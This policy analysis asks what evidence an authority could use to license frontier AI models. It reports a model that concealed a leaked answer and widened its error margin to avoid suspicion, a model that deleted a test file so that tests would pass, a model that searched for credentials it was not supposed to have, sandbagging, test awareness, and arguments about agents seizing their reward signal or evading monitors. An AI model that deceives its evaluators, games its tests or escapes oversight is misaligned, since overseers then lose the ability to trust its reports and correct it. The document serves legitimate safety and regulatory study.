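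The model's internals also helped to show how a violation happened. Anthropic had told an early version of the model not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that answer without disclosing the leak and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, but features linked to cheating became active once it had seen the answer. This suggests that the model exposed the answer by accident but deliberately concealed having seen it. Its written reasoning had already revealed the concealment, so the internal evidence mainly made it more credible that the leak was an accident.

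In another case, the tools gave different results. The model was told to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files, but it deleted a test file that its changes had broken. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, although the model's written reasoning never did. The sparse autoencoder showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here because it mentioned a grader so often, and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. Anthropic may well be right, but an assessor who had only the autoencoder would have found no sign of grader awareness.

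Even a clearly labelled feature can be hard to interpret. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active while an early version of the model searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Suppressing the feature stopped the search, because the model no longer considered searching. Amplifying the feature also reduced searching, because the model treated the search as dangerous and refused. High activation can therefore accompany either a violation or a refusal, so a licensing rule that capped it could penalise a model for refusing a dangerous action.

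Anthropic also tried to find out why training had made some kinds of misbehaviour more common, but found the changes hard to trace to particular internal representations. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases worked better, because it found examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

### What the findings changed

The clearest effect was on training. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found by monitoring features, such as tasks that taught the model bad habits. It never used the features directly as a training signal. Doing so might have taught the model to evade detection. A weaker version of this problem remains, because a developer who keeps fixing the flaws its detectors flag will tend to be left with the ones they miss.

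Release decisions seem to have depended on other evidence. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic initially withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Behavioural tests can show such an ability. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

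The internal findings did not change Anthropic's risk rating for Mythos 5.2, which stayed at "low" even though the measure of test awareness had reached its highest level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its argument. The rating may be right, because awareness alone does no harm, but a licensing authority would want to know in advance what result would have been too high. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the 5.2 card, thezvi asks the same question about Anthropic's hacking tests, where the company also concluded that the model was below its threshold.

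An authority couldn't easily compare these findings with those of other applicants. All of Apollo Research's examples of test awareness read from activations come from Anthropic. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, it cites only system cards that report spoken awareness, and it gives no example of test awareness from Google's cards. This doesn't show that those companies' models have less unspoken awareness. A rule that compared published findings could favour a developer that had never looked for unspoken awareness.

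### What the laboratories expect

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking. Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei feared that this might still be too late, because very powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

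Amodei nevertheless opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage, since it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He instead proposed making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release. By 2026, however, he was calling for compulsory technical testing.

With 2027 weeks away, Anthropic has tools that find real problems, but the Mythos Preview results suggest that it is still some way from finding most of them reliably. One reason is the number of concepts a model can contain. In 2025 Amodei reported that researchers had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Gaps such as the missing feature for grader awareness are therefore to be expected.

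In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to more modest work. The team doesn't expect to understand a model fully and judges methods by whether they help with a measurable task.

The two companies' work is more similar in practice than their stated aims suggest. Anthropic's most useful experiment on Mythos Preview, which suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, required only the difference between two sets of activations, not an understanding of how the model works. The companies' disagreement matters more for what a law should anticipate. If Amodei is right, legislators could plan for a general scan in the 2030s, but if Google DeepMind's team is right, legislators should require particular checks, such as repeating safety tests with test awareness suppressed.

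### Whether anyone else can check

Nearly everything known about the internals of these models comes from the companies that want to sell them. Even an honest developer makes mistakes in describing its own work. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview three days after publication to make clear that attackers had tested only one key component of its monitoring system.

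Outsiders can check the documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how a centre at the research institute compared Anthropic's cards with those of OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, not the models themselves. To reproduce the 6.5% figure, an outsider would need the audit transcripts, the activations, the verbalizer and the grader's instructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and autoencoders for some open models, so outsiders can test the method on those models, but they can't check the result for Mythos Preview.

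In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI companies, proposed three remedies. The first is a minimum standard of access for outside evaluators, who should receive the model's unedited reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and its activations.

Second, a developer that uses steering to suppress test awareness in its own safety tests should let outside evaluators do the same, through an interface that applies the steering for them. This would let evaluators repeat the Mythos Preview experiment with scenarios that Anthropic didn't choose.

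Finally, Apollo Research wants external evaluators to get access equivalent to whatever the developer's own staff relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a licence would. The minimum standard is still needed, because under equal access alone, a developer that never examined its model's activations wouldn't have to let outsiders examine them, and the rule might discourage companies from looking.

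Apollo Research tests models for frontier developers and would gain from wider access, but its case doesn't depend on its word, because Anthropic's own results show the gap between stated and unstated test awareness. Apollo overstates its case when it says evaluators must assume that test awareness is always present and always materially affects the results. Most turns in the Mythos Preview audits showed no sign of it, and suppressing it had only a limited effect on several kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo's view that activations are harder to disguise than outputs is also uncertain, because some probes did badly on models that researchers had trained to lie.

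Outside evaluators had considerable access in 2026, but the best-documented access was for testing what models can do. AISI, METR and the evaluator Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security. METR also estimated that AI, including a model Anthropic hadn't released, was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. METR could hardly have made that estimate without seeing the company much as an employee does.

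METR still depended on Anthropic for some of its evidence. According to thezvi, its assessment of Mythos 5.2 included results that Anthropic had reported, such as the model's success on an internal set of research tasks. METR also tested an early version, which was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Access to activations would not solve either problem, because an outsider could still examine the wrong version of a model.

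Developers object that deeper access would expose trade secrets and make theft easier. Tlaie and Farrell list model theft, tampering and spying by states among the risks of remote evaluation. A version with fewer safeguards would be especially dangerous if stolen. Apollo Research replies that evaluators could work in protected, isolated environments, but leaves the technical details to future research.

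De facto white-box access would be enough for many useful checks. To repeat the steering experiment, an assessor could submit pairs of prompts to the developer's servers, which would compute the steering direction and apply it. The assessor would then send test scenarios and receive only the transcripts. Tlaie and Farrell note that sparse autoencoders and steering need access only to individual layers, while tracing the full path of a computation requires more. An authority could therefore start with the checks that reveal least about how the developer built the model.

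Tlaie and Farrell recommend combining technical protection with confidentiality agreements and strict rules for work on the developer's premises. One technical option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that processes data without letting the machine's operators read it. This could protect both the developer's secrets and the assessor's test scenarios, which the developer could use to train its next model if it saw them. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the best arrangement but not yet feasible, and suggested that national authorities accredit the evaluators.

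A secure facility must also let the assessor confirm which model is running. Anthropic did much of its internal analysis of Mythos Preview on early versions, and warns that their behaviour may not fully represent that of the final version. For a licence, somebody would have to repeat at least the most important checks on the exact weights the developer intends to release, and confirm that the developer doesn't change them afterwards.

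## Design and training evidence, and its place in licensing drugs, aircraft and reactors

A developer has records of what data and computing power it used to train a model, which behaviour it rewarded and how earlier versions scored. A model that behaves well only in tests can't alter the record of the rewards that shaped it. But it is hard to infer from these records how the model will behave, and licensing systems for other dangerous products differ in how far they rely on such inferences.

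### What the training record can show

Developers first train frontier models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward some outputs more than others. An assessor can search the training record for cases where bad behaviour was rewarded, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

A record with no such examples is much weaker evidence of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons. Developers find it hard to specify an objective that fully matches what they mean. Even if the objective is right, the model may learn a different goal that earns the same reward. For example, a model rewarded for helpful answers could learn the goal of helping people, or the goal of controlling whatever gives out the reward.

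Training data can support a claim that a model lacks a skill, but mainly when the model is narrow. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a developer could choose a domain that leaves out the skills needed to escape human control, such as persuasion and hacking. The developer could then be confident that the system would not escape by itself, even if it were superhuman in that domain. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest one such system, an AI that writes mathematical proofs, learns only from mathematics and computer science, and can act only on a proof checker. An assessor would still have to examine the data closely, because the computer science literature contains much about breaking into computers.

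A frontier model is general-purpose by definition, and its developer has a strong reason to keep it so, because learning about one subject helps a model with others. This transfer between subjects also weakens the evidence from filtering training data. A developer can remove attack code from the data, but a model that has learned programming, networking and debugging may still be able to work out an attack.

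The amount of computing power used in training is easier to verify. A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, applies this to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. With 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, C is about 4 × 10²⁵. A developer knows this figure before training starts, so an authority could use it in deciding whether to grant a licence to train.

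Training compute predicts ability fairly well among models with the same basic architecture, but Osogami points out that much of a modern agent's reasoning ability comes from the computing power it uses while working on a task. Many people may also run the same agent. If each run had an independent 1% chance of finding a dangerous shortcut, the chance that at least one of 100 runs found it would be 63%, although the training compute would be the same.

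A developer can show how well it understands its own training by predicting the results. Suppose it files a predicted range for a new model's score on each of 20 tests, and is 90% sure that each range will contain the score. If that confidence is justified and the errors are independent, it should miss about two, and it would miss six or more only about 1% of the time. Six misses would therefore be a good reason to delay a licence, though a weaker one if a single cause had shifted many of the scores together.

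The direction of the error also matters. A model that scores above its predicted range is more capable than the developer planned for, and one that scores below it may be sandbagging. Cedar, a sandbagging model that imitated a much smaller one in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, would probably have scored well below a prediction for its true size. But a developer can protect itself from missed predictions by filing very wide ranges, and some abilities are hard to predict, as AISI found when a model solved Zero Energy earlier than predicted.

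Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. An assessor can run the same tests on checkpoints from before and after a stage of training to find out what that stage changed. This can reveal effects that are hard to predict from reading the data. For example, fine-tuning a model on code with security holes can make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code, which is known as emergent misalignment.

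Comparing checkpoints can also help assessors deal with sandbagging. If a model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks before a stage of training and 15% after it, the skill may have faded, the model may have learned to refuse, or it may be hiding what it can do. In each case the assessor knows that the model once had the skill, and can use the higher figure. The comparison is less useful for detecting a hidden objective, because a model that learned during that stage to conceal its goal might pass the same behavioural tests before and after.

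### Agents that nobody can safely test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving design evidence a much larger role, using it to decide which systems anyone may build. The proposal covers long-term planning agents, defined as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. Michael Cohen, the lead author, discussed it on a Center for AI Policy podcast in 2024. His central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its reward far into the future.

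The argument is that an agent that wants as much reward as possible has a reason to remove people from the process if it gets the chance, because people can withhold the reward. Cohen sets out the conditions under which this would happen. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and must act rationally under uncertainty. It must be unable to rule out in advance that taking over its own reward signal would count as success, and able to experiment with that signal at little loss to itself. A takeover must also be possible. An agent that had seized its reward signal would still face some risk of interruption, and it would keep using resources to reduce that risk because it could always reduce it a little further.

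Tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. Testers could give an agent a real opportunity to escape, but then it might escape. They could stage a fake opportunity instead, but an agent that recognised the fake would have every reason to behave until its release. Cohen adds that such staging might work for years, with hundreds of papers reporting its success, before the first agent saw through it. An authority could therefore infer very little about the next model from a method's success with earlier ones.

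Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this type, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. An authority would identify the type from the design. To judge capability without testing the finished agent, it would list the dangerous abilities and estimate what resources and training an agent would need to acquire them. Cohen suggests training compute as a crude measure but is unsure where to set the threshold, mentioning both "10 to the 20 something" and "10 to the 30 something" operations. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt, because even a perfect imitation is only about as competent as the person it imitates.

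The incentive argument is much weaker if training produces a loose collection of habits that happened to earn reward, rather than an agent that maximises reward. Cohen claims only that nobody knows how to build a safe long-term planning agent that is capable of escaping, not that every long-term planning agent would be dangerous. The behaviour of existing models doesn't settle the matter, because Cohen and colleagues are concerned with much more capable agents. OpenAI's o3, for example, still took covert actions when it suspected it was being tested, which a careful schemer would not have done.

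The argument about testing also assumes that testers can only watch the agent. Anthropic's steering experiment on Mythos Preview suggests that they could also suppress the agent's awareness of the test from inside, so the staging wouldn't have to be perfect. That experiment had clear limits, but better versions would weaken the dilemma.

The proposal is harder to apply now than in 2024, when Cohen described chatbots as strong imitators of human text with rather poor reinforcement learning added. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, and public models can complete some tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. The definition sets no minimum for a long period, so a developer could argue that a day is too short to count. An authority could respond with design evidence, such as the length of the training tasks and how far ahead the rewarded outcomes were.

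One of Cohen's own designs, "Boxed Myopic AI", shows why those details matter. An agent talks to a person in a sealed room and is meant to maximise only the reward it receives during the current episode. To leave, the person has to press a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. The agent's reward is therefore fixed before anything it said can affect the outside world, so it has nothing to gain from trying to influence that world. An assessor could check the room, the button and the reward rule without testing the agent. The assessor still couldn't be sure that training had produced an agent that maximises only the current episode's reward, and an agent confined to a room would be of limited commercial use.

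Cohen accepts that the rule would stop some harmless systems and doubts that anyone can yet draw a tight boundary. The authority would in effect reject every application for these agents, because it would treat all available test results as inconclusive until the science improved. That may be justified for an agent that could escape human control, but it makes it extremely important to decide correctly which agents are restricted, and training compute is a poor way to do that.

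Osogami would restrict autonomy instead, by limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human approval. If experience has shown that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very little risk, an agent may take T. This has the advantage that an authority can count actions more easily than it can measure an agent's effect on the world. But Osogami warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date it had chosen. Such an agent would earn every extension until that date.

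### Proof in place of tests

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called guaranteed safe AI, with which a developer could prove that a system is safe. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The verifier might produce a complete proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

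"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the guarantee they provide. A standard set of tests is at level 2, automated attacks that use the system's internals are at level 5, and strong guarantees begin at level 8. The paper's method doesn't depend on how the developer trained the AI. If a verifier checks every output before it takes effect, no one has to explain the network that produced it.

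The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If a system provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model, the probability that it does so in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9% for a thousand steps but 37% for a million. An agent that works for weeks would therefore need an extremely accurate world model, or one whose errors rarely matter.

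Writing the specification is often harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues think it is manageable for a machine that makes DNA, which could be proved never to produce certain pathogens, or for an AI that translates code between programming languages. It is harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. A developer could instead try to prove that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way of reading a model's beliefs, and existing lie detectors are not nearly good enough. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, may work until a capable system optimises against it and finds harmful actions the list doesn't cover.

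Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that formal proof works on systems whose rules are completely specified, while physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson adds that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the world to apply them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the method only moves the problem, because the developer then has to convince everyone that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather the developer spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's authors, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

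Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Where people are too complicated to predict, the model can allow for a range of behaviour and the verifier can check all of it. That is sound, but fewer useful systems will pass as the range widens. They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate enough world model must be possible. But that model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that no verifier could use. They themselves expect that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or readability.

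They also expected AI to do much of the proof-writing, which it increasingly does, so the shortage is now mainly of good specifications. For now, proof is better suited to the equipment around a frontier model than to the model. A developer might be able to prove that a login system admits only people with the right credentials, but not that the model will never help anyone carry out a cyberattack, because nobody has specified precisely what that would mean.

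### Drugs and repeatable trials

Regulators of other products have also had to decide how much to rely on analysis and how much on tests. In the United States, a company seeking approval for a new drug must provide substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug works. The company doesn't have to know how it works, but if the mechanism is unknown, federal labelling rules require the company to state that on the label. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still haven't settled how it works.

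Controlled trials make it reasonable to license a drug without knowing how it works. Researchers divide patients at random into one group that takes the drug and another that doesn't, so that the groups differ, apart from chance, only in the treatment. If the first group does better, the drug probably works. The molecule does not act differently because it is in a trial. Companies can also limit the harm from a bad drug by testing it for toxicity on a few people before giving it to many.

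Carpenter and Ezell identify several other conditions that AI doesn't meet, or doesn't meet yet. Regulators can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but developers and customers keep modifying AI systems, and it is unclear when a modified system counts as a new one. A company has to register a drug before testing it on people, so the regulator knows about the trial, while an AI company can run tests that no outsider hears about. A failed drug on a shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a thief could copy and run a model that its developer had decided not to release.

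Tests of AI also tend to cover only dangers that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare them with American regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Even drug regulators struggle to get all the evidence they ask for. For new drugs approved in 2008, companies agreed to carry out 85 studies after approval, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments.

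Carpenter and Ezell think the most serious obstacles are that an authority would find it hard to enforce rigorous testing and restrictions on development, and that AI evaluation is a poor match for a system built on large samples and well-defined risks. They do not think this rules out licensing for good, and *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their work, urges governments to consider licensing seriously. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The American law of 1906 did not let the government keep a new drug off the market, review before sale came in the 1930s, and Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962.

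Some questions about frontier models suit a controlled trial. To measure how much a model helps amateurs with a dangerous task, researchers could give a random half of a group access to the model and compare the two halves on a harmless version of the task. Such a trial would not show whether the model has a hidden objective, because a model with one could still help the participants well.

### Aircraft and known physics

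Aircraft certification relies much more on analysis. Section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness code for large aircraft requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and forbids any that a single failure could cause. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that last revised the section, defines an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the working life of all aircraft of a given type. The agency's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts this probability at about one in a billion per flight hour.

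Under the guidance, manufacturers show compliance by safety analysis and use ground, flight or simulator tests where these are necessary to confirm the effects of a failure. They could hardly do it the other way round, since by the rule of three they would need three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Analysis makes the task manageable by dividing it up. In one of the guidance's examples, a catastrophe requires two failures. One is a hidden fault with a probability of 1 in 1,000 of being present, and the other occurs about once in a million flight hours:

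1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

Engineers can check the second figure by experiment. By the same rule, they need three million hours without a failure, which about 340 copies of the part could accumulate in a year.

Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, so engineers also have to look for common causes, such as a fire that destroys both a system and its backup. They can do this because they know how the parts work and where they are. Nobody can yet divide a trained network into parts with known failure rates, and a single prompt can affect the whole network.

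The FAA recognises that complex aircraft software may be impossible to test exhaustively, and accepts "development assurance" instead. The manufacturer sets out everything the software must do, checks that these requirements are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them, working more rigorously where a malfunction would be more serious. The FAA therefore already relies on design evidence where lives are at stake. But development assurance depends on a complete list of requirements, which Dalrymple and colleagues find very hard to write for a chatbot. A developer's records of its training data and rewards describe a careful process without showing that the resulting model meets any such list.

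The FAA also doesn't require a probability where it can't calculate one. It exempts certain evacuation equipment from these requirements because the situations that lead to an emergency evacuation are so varied, and it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. An AI authority could similarly require features such as a tested way of shutting a model down, without asking the developer to estimate how often anyone would need it.

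### Reactors and failures too costly to observe

The United States licensed most of its nuclear reactors in two steps. A company submitted a preliminary safety analysis to get permission to build, and a final one to get permission to operate. The company had to calculate what would happen in a set of possible accidents, such as a break in a large coolant pipe. For that accident, the rules limited the calculated temperature of the metal around the fuel to 2,200 °F, or about 1,200 °C.

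Researchers tested the computer programs that calculate the effects of a broken main coolant pipe against experiments on smaller facilities, because nobody would break the pipe in a working power station to check the calculation. One of these facilities was a reactor in Idaho built so that they could drain its coolant. The results could be applied to a full-sized reactor because the physics of heat and of nuclear reactions is well understood. Operators also ran ordinary tests on pumps, valves and other equipment.

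Safety analysis can still overlook things. Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, analysts had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but in the accident a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Good physics did not prevent this failure of imagination, which was like the one Carpenter and Ezell describe in the financial stress tests.

### Which of them a frontier model resembles

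Researchers can study a frontier model more like a drug than like an aircraft or a reactor. They can give it to many users and measure what happens, but they only partly understand why. An authority could reasonably copy drug approval for harms that are frequent enough to count and not catastrophic, such as bad medical advice, provided that it retested the model after substantial changes.

The worst risks from AI are more like those of a reactor, because it would be too dangerous to wait and see how often a model escapes human control or helps to cause a catastrophe. Large training runs may also be as hard to hide as reactors, because the companies supplying the computing power might detect them, as Carpenter and Ezell note. An authority would therefore want to decide before a model operates, based on analysis. But reactor analysis depends on a physical theory that lets engineers apply the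 results of small experiments to large plants, and AI has no comparable theory. Scaling laws predict a model's general performance fairly well, but not its goals.

Engineers have built things without adequate theory before. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory eventually reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. In the meantime, people kept building bridges and learned from the collapses, which was tolerable because each collapse was a local disaster.

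The aircraft comparison works best for the safeguards around a model. The FAA requires manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden faults as far as is practical, but makes an exception if the aircraft would still meet its safety limits with the fault already present. Similarly, a developer that can't prove its model has no hidden objective could assume the model has one and try to show that monitoring, restricted access and human approval would still prevent a disaster. It could test those safeguards with a model it had trained to attack them.

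Such an argument would be weaker than the one for an aircraft because a capable model, unlike a faulty aircraft part, might look for ways around its safeguards. The safeguards also may not be independent. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, the two could share a flaw, and the developer could not multiply their failure rates to estimate the chance of both failing.

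## What present laws and government reviews accept as evidence

In 2026, developers had few authorities to which they could submit an argument that their safeguards would hold even if a model had a hidden objective. China assesses chatbots before the public can use them. The European Union requires a detailed report but lets the developer decide whether to release the model. Three American states require publication, and the federal government reviewed models against a standard it has not made public.

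| Regime | What the developer must show | What evidence it can use | Who may check, and with what access |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | That the risks are acceptable under criteria the developer has written | Mainly behavioural evaluations, plus a description of the design | Outside evaluators before release; the Commission, with access up to the weights |
| California, New York, Illinois | That it has published a safety framework and follows it | Its own assessments, in summary | Attorneys general; in Illinois, also an auditor with the "materials reasonably necessary" |
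| China | That sampled answers and training data are clean enough | Question banks, data samples, internal records | Regulators and testing bodies, through questions and documents |
| US federal review | Unpublished | Classified hacking benchmarks | Security agencies, with the access the developer grants |

### Reports and inspections in the European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that Llama 3.1 405B passed in 2024. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks, and to reduce the risks found. Developers may demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which describes these duties in more detail, or in another way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

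The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part that deals with dangerous models. Developers who sign it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that their model has not reached, and explain which tiers are acceptable and why. A signatory whose model had reached the top level of the developer's own framework, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models did for hacking, would have to define a higher one. Developers must also leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation.

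The Code has no figure comparable to the one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft. A developer may express its estimate in words, such as "probability: unlikely". Nobody can yet calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a frontier model, so a verbal estimate is more honest than a made-up number, but it makes it hard for the Commission's AI Office to hold two developers to the same standard.

The tiers also determine how the Code deals with hidden objectives. A developer must define the tiers by what the model can do, and may add what it tends to do. The developer can therefore argue that the model would be too weak to cause a disaster even if it had a hidden objective, without showing that it has none. This argument works only while the model still fails the relevant capability tests.

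The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". Its examples include question sets, practical tasks, simulated attacks, and trials of how much a model helps people. Interpretability is not among the examples, though nothing in the list excludes it. The Code also requires methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, for instance by sandbagging, and suggests fine-tuning, better prompts and more computing time. Fine-tuning exposed Cedar in the auditing game.

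The Code defines "state-of-the-art" as going beyond best practice, so the term could eventually come to include interpretability without any change to the Code. Anthropic has already repeated safety tests while suppressing its model's awareness of being tested. The AI Office could argue that other developers who rely on good behaviour in tests should do the same. A developer could reply that one company's experiment on its own model does not yet set a standard for everyone.

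The developer also submits design evidence in a Model Report, but only a "high-level description" of the architecture, training method and data. The AI Office could use this to identify the kind of model, but not to search for bad behaviour that training had rewarded. More usefully, the report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's safety argument would no longer hold, so officials can check later whether any of them has occurred.

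The report must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials can see from five samples what a test looked like, but not how often the model fails it. Even if all five are clean, the failure rate could be as high as 45%, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three.

A developer may skip parts of the process, including outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. This exemption could reward sandbagging, because a model that deliberately did badly on the benchmarks would be more likely to qualify. The reference model may not have had the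 full assessment either, because models released before the Code can serve as references unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

Unless an exemption applies, both the developer's staff and independent evaluators must test the model. Both groups should have adequate access, including "as appropriate" to activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores from which a model chooses its next token) and written reasoning. They should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data and, for most evaluations, at least 20 business days. This is close to the minimum access that Apollo Research wants, but the developer first decides what is appropriate. The developer must describe the access in its report, so the AI Office can see whether an evaluator only chatted with the model.

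If the developer advertises for evaluators and finds none who are qualified, it can go ahead and treat their absence as extra uncertainty. It can wait until the day of release to send the AI Office the Model Report, and sometimes up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim version, so officials who relied on the report alone could hardly stop a release in time.

Since August 2026, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act has also let the Commission evaluate a model itself, either to investigate systemic risks or when a developer's information is insufficient to judge compliance. The article mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) adds detailed rules that let the Commission request the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the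 system state" while using it. Its experts could probably use that ability to read activations and repeat a steering experiment.

The regulation also lets the Commission make a developer switch off logging during an evaluation, so the developer can't learn the test scenarios and train its next model on them. Experts must be independent, and the Commission considers any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. This may exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, who get most of their work from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

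In urgent cases the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market. It must show that there is a risk of serious damage and that the developer appears, on first examination, to have broken the Act (a prima facie finding). The burden of proof is on the Commission, but the standard is low. An unexplained pattern in a model's activations would probably not be enough by itself, because having one breaks no rule, but it could justify a closer investigation.

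An authority needs expert staff to use these powers, because access to activations is of little use if nobody there can interpret them. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter supported a call to enlarge the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and thought that hiring rules and pay would have to change.

### Disclosure and audits in American states

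California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same approach, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

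With each new model, a large developer must also publish its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports go on a public website, whereas comparable information in the EU goes to regulators. Publication lets rival laboratories and academics find mistakes, but the developer can redact trade secrets and security details. The EU's AI Office receives the Model Report with almost nothing removed.

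None of this specifies which evidence is good enough. A developer could base its framework entirely on behavioural tests, or on a few easy ones, and still comply by running them and publishing the results. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier California bill would have required annual outside audits and more disclosure about testing, but SB 53 dropped both. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

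The case for leaving the choice to developers is that they know the most about their models and tests soon go out of date. A legislature that wrote a fixed hacking test into law in 2025 would probably have had to replace it by now. Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* as a way to produce evidence for later laws, in which companies design and disclose their practices and public bodies check their claims. The checking is the weak point, because officials can't repeat a test from a summary of its results.

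Illinois has gone furthest towards solving this problem, with annual outside audits that begin in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and to assess the developer's internal controls. Cooley (2026) describes the audits as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended, but the task set by the Act is narrower. An auditor could catch a company that had promised a test and never run it, but would not have to decide whether the test was any good.

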